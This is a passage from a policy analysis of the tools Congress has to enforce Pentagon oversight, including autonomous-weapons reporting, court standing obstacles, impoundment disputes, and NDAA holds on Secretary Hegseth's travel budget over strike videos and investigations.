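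The administration could also weaken a safeguard by not spending money. Congress might increase the testing director's budget to examine autonomous weapons, and the White House might then withhold the money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids the president to withhold money permanently without Congress's consent. In 2025 GAO found several violations by civilian agencies, but the administration disputed the findings.

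### Why members of Congress struggle to sue

A member of Congress who discovers a violation usually cannot sue over it. Federal courts require plaintiffs to have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The Supreme Court ruled that any loss of legislative power was shared by all of Congress and too abstract to give individual members standing. In 2000, an appeals court relied on that ruling to dismiss a suit by Representative Tom Campbell and other members over the air war in Kosovo, noting that Congress could still pass a law or cut off funds.

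People closer to the dispute have also struggled to get courts to hear their cases. An Army captain sued in 2016, claiming that Congress had never authorized the war he was serving in against the Islamic State, and a judge dismissed his case. GAO noted that a Guantánamo detainee who challenged section 1035 in 2014 also lacked standing. A foreign civilian hurt by an autonomous drone would have a real injury, but American courts usually avoid judging military targeting decisions abroad. A company that lost a drone contract might get into court more easily, but it would want to protect its sales and might not care about human judgment.

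A whole chamber of Congress is probably the strongest plaintiff. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed the House to sue over the border wall, because spending without an appropriation would take away the House's power to refuse money. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision when the dispute ended, so the decision does not bind other courts. A Democratic House could authorize a similar suit in 2027 if the department spent money on a banned weapon. But the case could take years, and the department might finish the program before the court ruled.

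Recent cases on withheld money have added another obstacle to enforcing spending laws in court. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire within days. The Court said the Impoundment Control Act probably prevented aid groups from enforcing the spending laws through the kind of suit they had brought. The order was preliminary and did not decide whether withholding the money was legal, but the money could expire before a final ruling.

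Some plaintiffs have won by asserting their own rights. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by cancelling grants based on how the recipients' states had voted. Those recipients had lost specific grants, but no comparable group loses money when the Pentagon skips a notice about a drone. The congressional committees do lose information, but they are the plaintiffs courts are least willing to hear.

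### The hold on Hegseth's travel

Because courts offer so little help, Congress has tried to make delay in complying inconvenient for the Secretary of Defense. In September 2025, American forces attacked an alleged drug boat near Venezuela, then killed two survivors in a second strike. Lawmakers asked for the full video. The compromise text of the FY2026 NDAA withheld 25 percent of Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon submitted unedited video of all the boat strikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025). Trump signed the act on December 18.

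Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reported that Hegseth refused to release footage of the attack publicly but showed it to members of the two Armed Services committees. The threat of a hold may have helped persuade him to show it, although he was also under heavy public pressure. Six months later, senators were still asking for the complete video. Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth’s Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents* quoted Politico's judgment that "lawmakers still haven't gotten the information they want."

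In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed, in its FY2027 NDAA, to withhold 75 percent of the travel money for the Secretary's office until he handed over the boat videos and several other items. Among these items, AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) lists unredacted investigations of three strikes in Yemen and of the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 165 people on the first day of the war. In preliminary findings, officials had said the United States was responsible for the school strike and blamed outdated intelligence. The committee also wants a report on aid to Ukraine that an earlier law required, and information on how the department notifies Congress of sensitive military operations.

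Accounts of the House bill differ. *Senate targets Hegseth's travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* reported that the House committee would restrict 25 percent, while Mediaite relayed that the committee's bill did not contain the same restrictions. Both could be right if the committee kept a smaller hold. Representative Sam Liccardo also offered an amendment with the Senate's 25 percent limit on spending, which would apply until the department delivered the Yemen and Minab investigations.

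The larger hold would take effect much sooner. The table assumes that the office spends its travel money evenly over a fiscal year that begins on October 1.

| Version | Share the office may spend | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 law | 75% | End of June |
| Senate committee's FY2027 bill | 25% | End of December |

The FY2026 hold became law in mid-December, so on this schedule Hegseth would have had more than six months before he had to cancel a trip. Copp and Robertson reported in June that it was unclear how close he was to the threshold, which is consistent with the limit still being a few weeks away. The FY2027 version could restrict travel almost as soon as Congress enacted it. A smaller travel budget in the spring would also leave the office less room to delay than a hold that did not limit trips until summer.

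Even a 75 percent hold has limits. Liccardo's wording covers travel expenses of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so the Secretary could keep flying by cutting his staff's travel instead. The clause would not cover a trip that the Air Force paid for from its own account. Hegseth might also prefer to travel less if he considered the videos damaging enough.

A Senate staff member told Copp and Robertson that lawmakers were "trying to use all the tools for more enforcement now." Members of both parties backed the travel hold, but the same committee rejected, by 14 votes to 13, an amendment to bar money for operations against Iran without congressional authorization, according to Military Times. Senators who opposed the amendment were still willing to punish the Pentagon for withholding information about an operation. A sponsor of a condition on autonomous weapons might therefore find it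 easier to win a hold as a penalty for overdue reports than a ban on the weapons.

Such a hold would be stronger if it covered money the program needed. Withholding 10 percent of the $1 billion that House appropriators proposed for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or $100 million, could delay contracts that officials and companies are counting on. It would also put pressure on the people who run the drone program, who are more likely to have the missing test results.

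In early December 2026, the travel hold was still part of an unfinished NDAA. From January, Democratic majorities will be able to respond in other ways that do not need Trump's signature. Their committees can subpoena officials and call them to testify, and the Senate can refuse to confirm Pentagon nominees until overdue reports arrive. The Legal 500 notes that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the department's contracts and investments from the first two years of the administration. Subpoenas can be difficult to enforce for the same reason as the Antideficiency Act, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who do not comply. An empty post is harder for the department to ignore, although a president can fill many posts temporarily with acting officials.
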